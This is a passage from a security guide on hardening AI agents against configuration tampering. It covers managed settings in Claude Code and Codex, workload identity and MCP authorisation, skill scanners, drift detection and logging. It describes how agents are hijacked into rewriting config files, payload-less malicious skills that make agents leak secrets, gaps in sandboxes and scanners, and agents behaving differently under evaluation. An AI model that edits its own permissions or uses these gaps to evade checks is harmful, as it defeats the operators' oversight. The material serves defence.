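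Codex may have a similar weakness. By default, it can write to the project except for certain folders. OpenAI's documentation in May 2026 described the `.codex` and `.agents` folders as read-only when each "exists as a directory", but didn't cover what happens when they are absent. Codex's review of new hooks would probably stop the simplest version of the attack, but a team should still try to create the missing folders from inside the sandbox. The list of protected locations also leaves out AGENTS.md, the file that NVIDIA's malicious library wrote.

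One agent's protection may not cover another agent's files. The blog post *AI Coding Tools' Config Files Are Now an Attack Surface* describes a demonstration in which a researcher hijacked GitHub Copilot and had it write hostile entries into Claude Code's MCP configuration in the same folder. If two agents share a project, each agent's configuration should be read-only to both.

### Which settings can administrators lock?

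Claude Code and Codex both let an organisation set limits that a project's files can't loosen. The table compares the main limits, as Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* described them in mid-2026.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Turn off the mode that skips prompts; ignore all permission rules except central ones | Limit which approval policies a user can choose |
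| File access | Accept only a central list of extra readable locations | Require read-only mode or writing only in the workspace; forbid reading chosen files |
| Network | Block every address outside a central list, without asking the user | Set central lists of allowed and denied addresses |
| Hooks | Block hooks from users and projects | Run only managed hooks |
| MCP servers | Accept only a central list | Accept only servers whose name and identity match a central list |

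The Codex rule for MCP servers partly addresses Mindgard's complaint about changed commands, because Codex identifies a local server by its command and disables the server if the command no longer matches. OpenAI's example specifies only a program, with no arguments. If Codex checks only the program, an intruder might be able to make an approved program start another one, as OX Security did with Flowise.

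Users can override some centrally managed settings. Codex separates "requirements", which users can't override, from "managed defaults", which they can change during a session. An administrator who sets the sandbox mode only in the defaults file therefore hasn't enforced it. Similarly, when an administrator sets the model centrally in Claude Code, users can still switch to another unless the administrator also restricts the list of available models.

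Claude Code can take central settings from Anthropic's console, device-management software or a file on the machine. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that sets any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others without warning. If an organization keeps its security restrictions in a file on each machine, and someone later uses the console to set how long Claude Code keeps old sessions, most of those restrictions stop applying because the console outranks the file. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to merge the sources, and a status screen lists any that Claude Code skipped. Codex is safer here because it combines its sources field by field.

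Both products can also start without the central policy. Codex uses a saved copy if it has a valid one, but if it has none and can't fetch the policy, it continues without one. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code behaves much the same by default, and on a machine with no saved copy it may open the session while still fetching the restrictions. A disposable machine helps isolate a new agent, but it never has a saved copy, so the agent risks starting without the policy at every launch.

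The shop can avoid the gap by building the locks into the image. This also helps when the model address points somewhere other than Anthropic's service, because Claude Code then doesn't fetch the console's settings, except through a special gateway that delivers settings itself. A company that routes requests through an ordinary gateway therefore gets no policy from the console. If an agent relies on the console for its policy, an intruder who redirects its traffic also removes that policy.

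If the list of approved MCP servers in a settings file is invalid, Claude Code allows no servers until someone corrects the list. But if the whole file is malformed, Claude Code ignores it, including every lock in it. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can also edit the file, so the organization mostly has to trust developers who have those rights not to change it.

Only an organisation's Owners can edit Claude Code's settings in the console. An intruder with an Owner's account could send a hook to every developer, but in an interactive session each developer sees a warning and has to accept the hook first. Sessions in a code editor's extension apply such changes for the current run without waiting for approval. The console sends the same settings to everyone, so a team has to use another method to try a new policy on ten people. OpenAI's console can assign different requirements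 to different groups.

### A launch sequence for the support agent

The shop can give its agent rights in stages rather than all on the first day. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Stage | Users and data | What the agent can do | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff, with invented orders | Use every tool on test systems | It can't write to its configuration or reach an unlisted address; hostile text in a returns form triggers no refund |
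| 2 | Staff, with real orders | Look up orders | It opens only the order under discussion in 200 conversations |
| 3 | 2% of customers | Look up orders and propose refunds for a person to approve | Staff find no wrong proposal among 300 |
| 4 | All customers | Issue refunds up to £20; a person approves larger ones | The team returns to stage 1 after any change of prompt, tool or model |

The team should write down the checks before launch, because people under a deadline tend to accept weak results. Stage 1 results aren't conclusive, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. On a platform such as AWS's, stage 3 also needs its own endpoint.

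Three hundred proposals without a mistake are weaker evidence than they seem. If the agent made a wrong proposal 1% of the time and conversations were independent, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no mistakes in 300. The test therefore makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but at a shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, the agent could still make up to 100 mistakes a month. The test also covers only ordinary customers. An attacker will look for an unusual request that works, which is a reason to keep the limit on automatic refunds low.

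At the end of stage 1, the team records a baseline, a description of the approved agent for later comparison. It should include:

- the signed manifest, with exact versions of the agent's software and, where possible, the model
- the tool descriptions that each MCP server sent
- the settings in force, as the software itself reports them, including any source it skipped
- the settings and instruction files that should not exist
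- the addresses the agent contacted, the rights it held and the people who could edit its console
- normal activity, such as tool requests per conversation and the share of conversations that lead to a refund.

The team can easily forget to record in the baseline which files are missing. A list of digests for existing files would not have revealed the new settings file in CVE-2026-25725. The activity figures from stage 1 come from staff playing customers, so the team should measure them again in stage 3. The team should also keep the baseline where neither the agent nor a single administrator can alter it.

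### What governments advise

The May 2026 guidance is the fullest official advice on this subject. Agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

The agencies treat agents as ordinary computer systems with some extra risks, and recommend fitting them into existing security programmes. At the design stage, they advise separating agents by function, using several layers of protection and deciding in advance where a person must approve an action. They also want each agent to have its own identity. Developers should restrict tools to approved versions, be able to return to a known good version, and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. For deployment, the agencies recommend starting with little access and adding more in phases.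 An agent should stop and ask a person when it is unsure, and agents should not be able to write to their own logs.

One of their invented scenarios resembles the furniture shop. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent, grants it broad access and checks permissions only at startup. An intruder who takes over the component uses those old permissions to reach account functions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at each request and separating the agents would have helped, but read-only configuration would not have, because nobody changed the configuration.

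The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This makes most sense as a starting point, with each further right depending on evidence, as in the launch sequence. Taken literally, the advice would limit the shop's agent to questions about opening hours and products, since orders contain customers' addresses. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-impact actions and supply credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never did such work. They conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

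The main weakness of the agencies' guidance is that it contains dozens of recommendations without ranking them or estimating their cost, so a small organization that can't follow them all gets little help deciding what to do first. The incidents at Smithery, Railway and OpenClaw suggest starting with narrow credentials, isolated builds and a protected console.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST (the standards body), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, which for the shop would mean repeating the stage 1 checks after an incident. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. An agent that follows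 tampered configuration falls outside that definition, but the advice on containment is still useful.

NIST has not yet provided the detailed controls that many organisations are waiting for. It plans several "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue, SP 800-53, for particular kinds of AI system. One would cover single agents and another would cover groups of agents. In May, a NIST official said that the draft for agents was due in late summer to early autumn and that the agency would finalise the guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In slides from the same month, NIST (2026) reserves a separate volume for agents.

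The draft seems to be late. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals when NIST updated it on 20 October. The only overlay text available was a January outline for predictive AI. The update mostly changed the project's name, because a September executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and the remedies for them, with comments open until 18 December. It gives defenders a shared vocabulary, but it isn't a set of controls the shop could apply.

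### What this caution costs

Hardening limits some agents' usefulness more than others'. A customer support agent has no reason to edit its own instructions, so making them read-only sacrifices almost nothing. Coding agents and agents that learn are harder to restrict because people use them partly for their ability to write and change files.

An agent that learns needs somewhere to save its notes and new skills. The shop could give it a writable folder that the software doesn't load as configuration, and move a skill into the read-only area after somebody has tested it. The agent would repeat some mistakes while its new skill waits for review, but that delay is acceptable for refunds. The shop could let the agent immediately reuse a note about which courier answers the phone, provided the agent has only read-only tools. A coding agent that wants to change AGENTS.md can propose the edit for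 review like any other change.

Approval prompts slow developers down, and many avoid them. The same blog post on configuration files cites research at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that recorded 440 Codex sessions, 401 of them with approvals switched off. The post describes this as 91% of users, but the figure is 91% of sessions, and one person can run many. The researchers were studying services that relay requests to models, and those services' customers may not be typical. If the true share is even half as high, a policy that brings back every prompt will be unpopular. Anthropic also points out that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so an annoyed developer can switch to a tool without managed settings.

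OpenAI (2026) tries to reduce interruptions in its internal use of Codex without removing the limits. It confines Codex to a sandbox, allows connections to known addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox and approves the low-risk ones, as well as some riskier ones that the user has clearly authorised. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. Because the reviewer is also a model that reads text, hostile text might mislead it, so the sandbox is the more dependable protection.

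Strict permission settings can also break legitimate work. If an organisation configures Claude Code to apply only central permission rules, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, loses its advance permission to write to the folder a user has connected. In sessions that require approval before edits, Cowork can't show the approval prompt, so every write fails until an administrator adds a rule for the folder.

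Administrators can also prevent Claude Code from starting until it has fetched a fresh copy of the central policy. This closes the gap at launch, but nobody can start work if Anthropic's server is unreachable. The tradeoff is reasonable on machines that hold production credentials but probably not worthwhile for everyone else, particularly if the locks are already in the image.

However, pinning software versions can delay security fixes. CVELogic's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*, a copy of the advisory, explains that users with standard automatic updates received the fix for CVE-2026-25725 without doing anything. A team that had built an older version into its image would have kept the flaw until somebody rebuilt the image. The shop should therefore rebuild and retest its image regularly, and sooner when a vendor announces a security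 fix.

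## Who may change an agent, and under whose identity should it act?

Even after hardening its support agent, the furniture shop has to decide which staff may edit the agent's prompt and permissions, and what the agent may do when it signs in to the order system. These decisions are no longer separate if somebody runs the agent under an administrator's account, because the agent can then do whatever the administrator can, including edit its own configuration.

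### Administrator sign-in

A password and a six-digit code protect a management console poorly because a fake sign-in page can collect both and pass them to the real console within seconds. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST staff members, describes how attackers get past phone approval prompts by sending them repeatedly until the victim approves one.

A passkey or a hardware security key resists phishing. When an administrator registers one with a console, the device creates a secret key for that console's web address and keeps it. At each sign-in, the console sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the open page, and the device signs both. A fake page has a different address, so it can't obtain a signature that the real console would accept.

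A security key doesn't stop a thief who copies the session cookie after sign-in, so the console should keep administrators' sessions short. It also shouldn't offer a weaker way to get access, such as resetting the sign-in by email, because an intruder will use that instead.

Few administrators need their rights all day, so staff can work from ordinary accounts and request temporary rights when needed, such as permission to edit the support agent's prompt for one hour. If an administrator needs such rights for two hours a week, an intruder who takes over the account at a random moment has about a 1% chance (2 of 168 hours) of finding them active. The intruder can still wait for the next request or make one, so a colleague should approve each request, or at least receive an alert.

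### Two-person approval

One developer at the shop proposes a new refund rule, a second developer reads and approves it, and a release program makes it live. Neither developer can write to the live agent directly. The software has to enforce this because people can bypass a review process, as somebody did with xAI's process for Grok's prompt. Changing the approval requirement should also take two people. Otherwise one administrator could switch it off, edit the prompt and switch it back on.

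Coding agents make it harder to tell whether two people have checked a change. If a developer has an agent write a change and then approves it, the record may show two names even though only one person has read it. A team should treat the agent's work as that of the person who ran it and require someone else's approval. Agents should also work under accounts that can propose changes but not approve them, because an agent using a developer's own login could approve a colleague's change in the developer's name.

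Two-person approval stops a thief with one stolen account or a single dishonest employee, but not two people working together, and it does little if the second person approves without reading the change. A small team can't read every change carefully, so the shop could require two people to approve changes to the system prompt, permissions, tools, hooks, model address and list of administrators, but let one person correct the opening hours.

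Emergencies need a separate rule. Suppose the agent starts refunding every order at 3 a.m. and only one engineer is awake. That engineer should be able to stop the agent or remove its refund tool without a second person's approval, because a mistake would interrupt service but wouldn't give an intruder new powers. Writing a new prompt or adding a permission should still take two people.

If the team needs a way around even that, it can keep an emergency account whose security key sits in a safe. Any use of it should alert the whole team, the account's rights should expire within an hour, and a second person should review the change the next morning. If staff open the safe every week, the normal process is probably too slow.

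### An identity for the agent

A program can't touch a security key, so an agent needs another way to prove what it is. The quickest method is to give it a person's login or a permanent API key, and NIST reports that both are common. With a shared login, the shop's records can't show whether an employee or the employee's agent issued a refund. A permanent key doesn't prove identity, because the order system accepts it from anyone who has it. People also tend to leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

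A workload identity belongs to a running program rather than to a person, and other systems can verify it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want each agent to have unique keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, refusing access to any agent or key not listed, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. At the shop, that comparison could reveal a second support agent that an intruder had created in the console.

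### How a new agent gets its first credential

A team can keep an agent's passwords in a secure store, but then the agent needs a password for the store. SPIFFE, a set of open standards for workload identity, avoids this problem by relying on facts about a program that a trusted system can observe. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, software that puts the standards into practice. For the shop's agent, the process could work like this:

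1. An administrator gives the SPIRE server a description of the agent, such as the digest of its container image and the account it runs under. The server will give the name "support-agent" to a program that matches.
2. A machine starts, and a small SPIRE program on it contacts the server. The server confirms which machine it is, using evidence from the cloud provider or a security chip.
3. The support agent starts and asks the SPIRE program for an identity over a connection inside the machine. It presents no password.
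4. The SPIRE program finds out from the operating system or container software which program is asking, and compares the answer with the description.
5. If they match, the support agent receives a signed identity document that soon expires.
6. The agent presents the document to the shop's authorisation server, which issues access tokens under the OAuth standard. The server returns a token that allows the agent to look up orders for 15 minutes.
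7. The agent sends the token with each request. The order system checks who issued it, when it expires, which system it is for and what it permits.

CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* confirms that SPIFFE verifies both the machine and how the program got onto it. According to Evertrust, which sells certificate software, SPIRE reissues a program's identity every hour, and a program that restarts on another machine has to qualify again.

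The exchange of an identity document for an OAuth token follows *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF whose details could still change. OAuth software often proves its identity with a stored secret, which the draft replaces with the SPIFFE identity document.

This method removes the stored password, but the shop now has to trust the cloud provider, the SPIRE server and the descriptions on it. Anyone who can edit a description can give the support agent's name to a different program, so those edits need two-person approval too. Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, warns that unless the descriptions are narrow, any program on a verified machine can claim any identity registered for that machine. The opening-hours lookup could then obtain the refund tool's identity if both ran on the same machine.

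### How long does a stolen credential work?

Suppose the shop gives its agent a key valid for 365 days, and a thief copies it at a random moment. On average, the key will remain valid for half of that time, or about 182 days. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has an average of 7.5 minutes left, which is 35,040 times shorter.

The thieves Read and McCarthy tracked tested stolen keys within 30 minutes and began using one heavily four days later. The table applies those two delays to three credentials, assuming nobody notices the theft and cancels them.

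| Credential | Average time left | Chance it works 30 minutes later | Chance it works four days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365-day key | 182.5 days | Over 99.9% | 98.9% |
| One-hour identity document | 30 minutes | 50% | None |
| 15-minute token | 7.5 minutes | None | None |

An automated attack can do a lot in 7.5 minutes, so a token also needs narrow permissions, which Smithery's lacked.

The calculation assumes that the thief copied the credential and left. An intruder who still controls the agent's machine can request a new token whenever the old one expires, because each request comes from the right program on the right machine. Such an intruder could obtain 26 tokens in succession during the six and a half hours between Railway's break-in and the alert that reached an engineer.

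Short credential lifetimes also limit an intruder's access after the team has removed them. Suppose the intruder left with a fresh one-hour identity document and used it in its last minute to get one more token. Their access would end about 75 minutes after the team cleaned the machine, whereas a copied 365-day key would keep working until it expired or somebody cancelled it.

NIST also points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth that ties a token to a private key held by the program. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without that key. This doesn't solve the problem of a compromised machine, where an intruder can often use the key as well.

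### Acting on a customer's behalf

The support agent may need to open orders from thousands of customers in a day, but in any one conversation it should open only the orders of the customer it is talking to. If the order system checks only the agent's identity, a customer could persuade the model to reveal a stranger's address. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its rights for somebody who doesn't have them.

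The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. A malicious insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. In another scenario, an intruder takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The intruder's actions appear in the records as those of a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

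Delegated authority addresses this by limiting the agent to the permissions of the person it is helping. The customer signs in, and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies both the customer and the agent. The order system allows only what both are permitted to do. If the agent may look up orders and this customer has placed three, it can open only those three. Hostile text could still make the agent misuse that customer's rights, for example by cancelling an order, but it couldn't make the agent use anyone else's.

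A token that permits "refunds" is still broad. With per-action authorisation, a policy service checks each refund separately, including its amount, the order and the customer. It might allow £15 for a damaged cushion and refuse £900 for a sofa that the customer has already returned. NIST mentions two OAuth-related specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission as specific as one refund on one order. Transaction Tokens, still in development, would carry such limits when one agent passes work to another, so that rights narrow with each handoff.

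The timing of the check matters too. Suppose a session starts at 9:50, and at 10:00 the shop withdraws the agent's permission to issue refunds. If the software checked that permission only at the start, the agent could keep issuing refunds until the session ended, which on AWS's platform could be as late as 17:50. If the agent had to renew a 15-minute token, the permission would last until 10:15 at most. If the software checked the permission on every request, the agent would lose it immediately.

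The Australian agency and its partners recommend checking every request with a central policy service and requiring fresh proof of identity before each privileged request. But the agent can't work when the policy service is down. If a team lets every request through during an outage, intruders have a reason to cause one.

### What the MCP specification requires

Many agents reach their tools through MCP, so its rules affect how much of this protection they get. The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). They are part of the version that Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced in July. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, described that version as current in September.

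An agent's software must state which MCP server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. An intruder who takes over the opening-hours server therefore cannot use the tokens sent there to access the refund server. The software must also send the token with every request, so the server can check it each time.

A server must not forward the token it receives to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding could let a program bypass the server's limits and could put the wrong identity in the other service's records.

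The same guidance describes a confused deputy problem in MCP servers that connect many programs to an outside service under a single identity. If the outside service has stored a user's earlier approval of that identity, it may skip the consent prompt when the request comes from an attacker's program. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent separately for each program.

These rules leave large gaps because authorisation is optional in MCP and the rules cover only servers that an agent reaches over the web. Servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate with it directly should take their credentials from the environment. Amazon Q's flaw showed that this is risky when the environment holds more than the server needs.

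An agent can start with few rights and request more when a server refuses an action, which the specification calls step-up authorisation. The shop's agent could start with order lookups and request the refund right only when a customer needs it. But the new request also includes the rights the agent requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says this is useful for long tasks.

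It also means that an agent's rights tend to grow during a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead advise revoking extra rights as soon as the sub-task that needed them is finished. The shop could satisfy both by handling each refund in a separate short session with its own token.

Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's review of the release candidate, objects that the specification still leaves out agent identity, per-request authorisation, delegation and audit. The objection is mostly fair. A server can use the details of a request to decide which rights to require, so the shop's server could require an extra right for refunds above £20, but the specification doesn't oblige it to.

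MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could obtain a user's password this way and impersonate the user. The protocol advises against using the feature for sensitive information, so a team should treat any request for a password as suspicious.

### Why an agent should not edit its own permissions

The shop's permission settings matter most when the model makes a mistake or somebody misleads it. If the agent can edit those settings, the same mistake or deception can lead it to remove them. Rapid7 lists CVE-2026-45001, a flaw in OpenClaw before version 2026.4.20 that let a manipulated model change protected operator settings.

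Blocking direct edits isn't enough if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent that can create other agents might create one with wider permissions, and an agent that can edit the descriptions on the SPIRE server might obtain another program's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to set an expiry time for delegated rights and record who granted them. They also say the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

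The support agent can still report that its £20 limit is too low for most damaged items. A developer can then propose a higher limit, which goes through two-person approval like any other change.

### NIST's project on agent identity

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February concept paper, proposes that NIST demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. It lists SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP among the candidates, but consists mostly of questions. These include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to apply least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs) when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do.

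Least privilege is harder to apply to some agents than to others. The shop can list the few actions its support agent needs, but a coding agent may have a good reason to run almost any command. Restricting the files and systems a coding agent can reach may be more practical than listing every allowed action in advance.

The proposed project covers agents that an organisation runs itself, not agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would help with the shop's support agent but not with a shopping agent that a customer sends to the shop's website. NIST considers consumer agents a greater challenge because a company has little control over their identities and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the two share a login.

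The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and says the demonstration project is planned. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the centre now reviews feedback continuously. Organisations don't have to wait for the demonstration, because NIST's post says they can already use existing standards to issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials.

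### A valid identity with altered instructions

If an intruder edits the support agent's prompt through the console, the container image keeps the same digest, SPIRE issues the usual identity, and the order system accepts the usual token. These checks establish which program is running and what it may do, but not whether the shop approved its instructions.

Remote attestation, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, would detect an altered image, but not an altered prompt that the agent loads from the console afterwards. The shop could have its authorisation server compare the live configuration with the signed manifest before issuing each token. An agent with an altered prompt would then lose access within 15 minutes, unless the intruder could also falsify the comparison.

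That check would still miss a false delivery record from a compromised tool server, but the agent's narrow rights would limit the harm. The agent might refund £20 to the wrong customers, but it couldn't approve a larger refund or open the payroll system.

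## How can tampering be noticed and undone?

Narrow rights limit the damage a tampered agent can do, but somebody still has to find and remove the change. The furniture shop can scan files before an agent uses them, compare the live configuration with the approved one, review the console and credential logs, and test how the agent behaves. The table shows which of these checks would probably detect each of four changes to the shop's support agent.

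| Change | File scan | Configuration comparison | Log review | Behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new delivery skill contains a hostile script | Often | No, if the team approved the skill | No | Only if a test makes the agent run the script |
| An intruder raises the refund limit in the console | No | Yes | Yes, if the log is intact | Probably |
| The operator of a remote tool rewrites its description | No | Only if the team stored the approved description | No | Perhaps |
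| An intruder uses the console to add a prompt line that applies to one order number | No | Yes | Yes, if the log is intact | Almost never |

### Scanning files before use

SkillGate, an open-source scanner from July 2026, checks skills before a coding agent loads them. It first searches each skill for 530 text patterns that often appear in attacks. A skill with no match goes straight to the agent. If a pattern matches, SkillGate sends the matching passages and some of the surrounding text to a language model, which decides whether the skill is malicious.

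*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the scanner on 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 malicious ones written by hand for a benchmark. It caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17. Each check took 0.8 seconds on average. The scanner sent only a third of the skills to the model, which read 77% less text than if it had received every file in full.

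The patterns alone caught 90% of the malicious skills but also flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones. The model cleared nearly all of those harmless skills, but it also cleared about 20 malicious ones. The test assumed an attacker who doesn't know about SkillGate. Its patterns are public, so a careful attacker could check a skill against them before publishing it.

Some harmful skills give a scanner very little to match. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) describes skills that contain no recognisable harmful code or commands. Each skill states what the attacker wants in ordinary prose, and the agent writes the harmful code itself. Two existing scanners, SkillScan and LLM Guard, caught none of the original skills, although they caught 62% to 99.8% of attacks of two older kinds. Agents leaked the targeted secrets in 28% to 78% of tests,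 depending on the agent and model.

SkillGate would probably pass such a skill without showing it to the model, unless the team changed a setting so that the model reads every file. That change might help, because the result doesn't show that a capable model reading the whole skill would also miss the attack. SkillScan only looks for suspicious code and phrases, and LLM Guard uses a set of narrow classifiers. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on one collection of malicious skills that express the harm in plain language. A scanner from the technology company Cisco caught 7.5% of them with fixed rules and 96.8% when it added a language model, but those skills were not designed to evade that scanner.

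A scanner's published rates are a poor guide to how it will do on other skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and the SkillGate researchers also tested Cisco's scanner with a language model.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
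| Yang, Ying and colleagues | 88.1% to 95.1% | 16.6% to 17.8% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 92.7% | 36.6% |

*SkillGate* counted only findings that the scanner rated critical, which explains much of its low result. The tests also used different skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar skills directly, by training simple detectors on some collections and testing them on others. The strongest detector caught 95.6% of malicious skills from the new sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The shop should therefore try a scanner on skills it already uses and trusts before letting the scanner block anything.

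Yang, Ying and colleagues compared six scanners. The best overall missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, for about a tenth of a cent per skill. With a more expensive model, the same scanner cost 51 cents per skill and flagged 30.8% of harmless ones. Many false alarms came from normal uses of a password or key. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill because it sent its key to the service that had issued it.

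Across three models, the best scanner missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had detected the threat and then dismissed it. For a skill that will handle refunds, someone should read the scanner's findings as well as its verdict.

### Comparing the live configuration with the approved one

Configuration drift is a difference between the approved configuration and the one in use. The shop already compares its agent with a signed manifest at launch and can repeat the comparison every few minutes.

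*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that computes a digest over 18 parts of an agent's definition, including the system prompt, model, tools and access level. If the digest changes, the software lists the changed parts and alerts a person. It also stores when a change supposedly happened and when the record of it arrived. A large gap between the two times can expose a backdated change, such as the commit that Miasma's operators dated March 2020.

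Such a comparison can find changes only in the parts it includes. Quadri's list has no separate entry for hooks or the model address, so an intruder might redirect the agent's traffic without changing the digest. The shop should add both to the list and compare the settings in force as well as the files on disk.

Like the manifest check, the comparison misses changes to a provider's model or a remote tool. An intruder could also edit the prompt and restore it between two checks. The console can catch this by starting a check whenever somebody saves a change.

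An agent can also act against its settings without the settings being changed. If the shop's settings require a person to approve refunds but the agent usually issues them alone, the digest still matches. Quadri's software therefore records how much human oversight each session had and compares that with the setting.

### Why most alerts are false

A comparison finds every difference, but staff make most changes on purpose, so a person or program still has to pick out the malicious ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 configuration changes a month and one of them is malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In an average month, it produces:

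- correct alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alerts: 999 × 0.02 = 19.98
- all alerts: 20.93, or about 21

The chance that any one alert is right is 0.95 ÷ 20.93, or about 4.5%.

One person can check 21 alerts a month, about one each working day, but may stop reading them carefully after months of false alarms. A detector that caught every malicious change would raise the share of correct alerts to only 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%. The company could achieve part of that cut by giving less attention to changes that match a recorded approval by two people, but it would then be more likely to miss a malicious change that two people had approved.

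The same arithmetic applies to SkillGate. In its test, 9.1% of the skills were malicious and 87.5% of its flags were right. Yang, Ying and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or 0.16%. With the same error rates, only about 10% of SkillGate's flags would be right there. Yang, Fu and colleagues cite a February 2026 report that about 20% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious, and at that rate about 94% of flags would be right. A flag is therefore more likely to be right when the skill comes from a source with a higher share of malicious skills.

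### Reviewing console and credential logs

The console's log shows who changed the agent and when, and the credential log shows which program used each key and from where. These logs could reveal an administrator editing the prompt at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar country, or a refund key being used on a machine that has never run the agent.

If somebody has stolen an account, the name in the log doesn't show who made the change. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording an approval for every change to a system prompt. An organization can then match each edit to its approval and investigate any edit without one. This method misses changes that bypass the console, such as direct writes to the prompt database, unless the database keeps its own log.

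These methods fail if the intruder can edit the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Moving the log into the management console protects it from the agent, but an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account could still change the prompt and then delete the record of the change. The agent and the console should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate store. Their accounts should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent's administrators should have no control over the store.

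A log can also make later edits visible. In Quadri's software, each entry includes a digest of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of digests. But anyone who holds the secret key used to compute the chain can rebuild all of it around a false entry. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest digest to an outside organisation.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes each action to the log before running it, so that no action can happen without a record. The drawback is that the agent can't act when the log is unavailable. That restriction seems reasonable when the agent is issuing refunds, but excessive when it is answering questions about opening hours.

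The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide for security teams, recommends recording the time, the user or program responsible, the prompt, the reply, the model version and every tool call, and keeping each version of the system prompt. Teams need to log the model's exact replies because an investigator may not be able to reproduce them later. They also have to restrict who can read the log.

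### Testing behaviour

Of the four checks, only behaviour tests could detect a change without access to its cause. The team sends the agent a fixed set of requests and compares the results with those of the approved version. The comparison should cover the agent's actions, such as whether it offered a refund and for how much, rather than its wording.

If a tampered agent behaves differently in 1% of sessions, the team needs about 299 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing the altered behaviour at least once, because the chance of missing it in every test is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This is the same calculation as for the shop's 300 trial refund proposals. If the behaviour appears in 0.1% of sessions, the team needs 2,995 tests. These figures also assume that the team recognises the behaviour when it appears, which requires knowing the right answer for each test.

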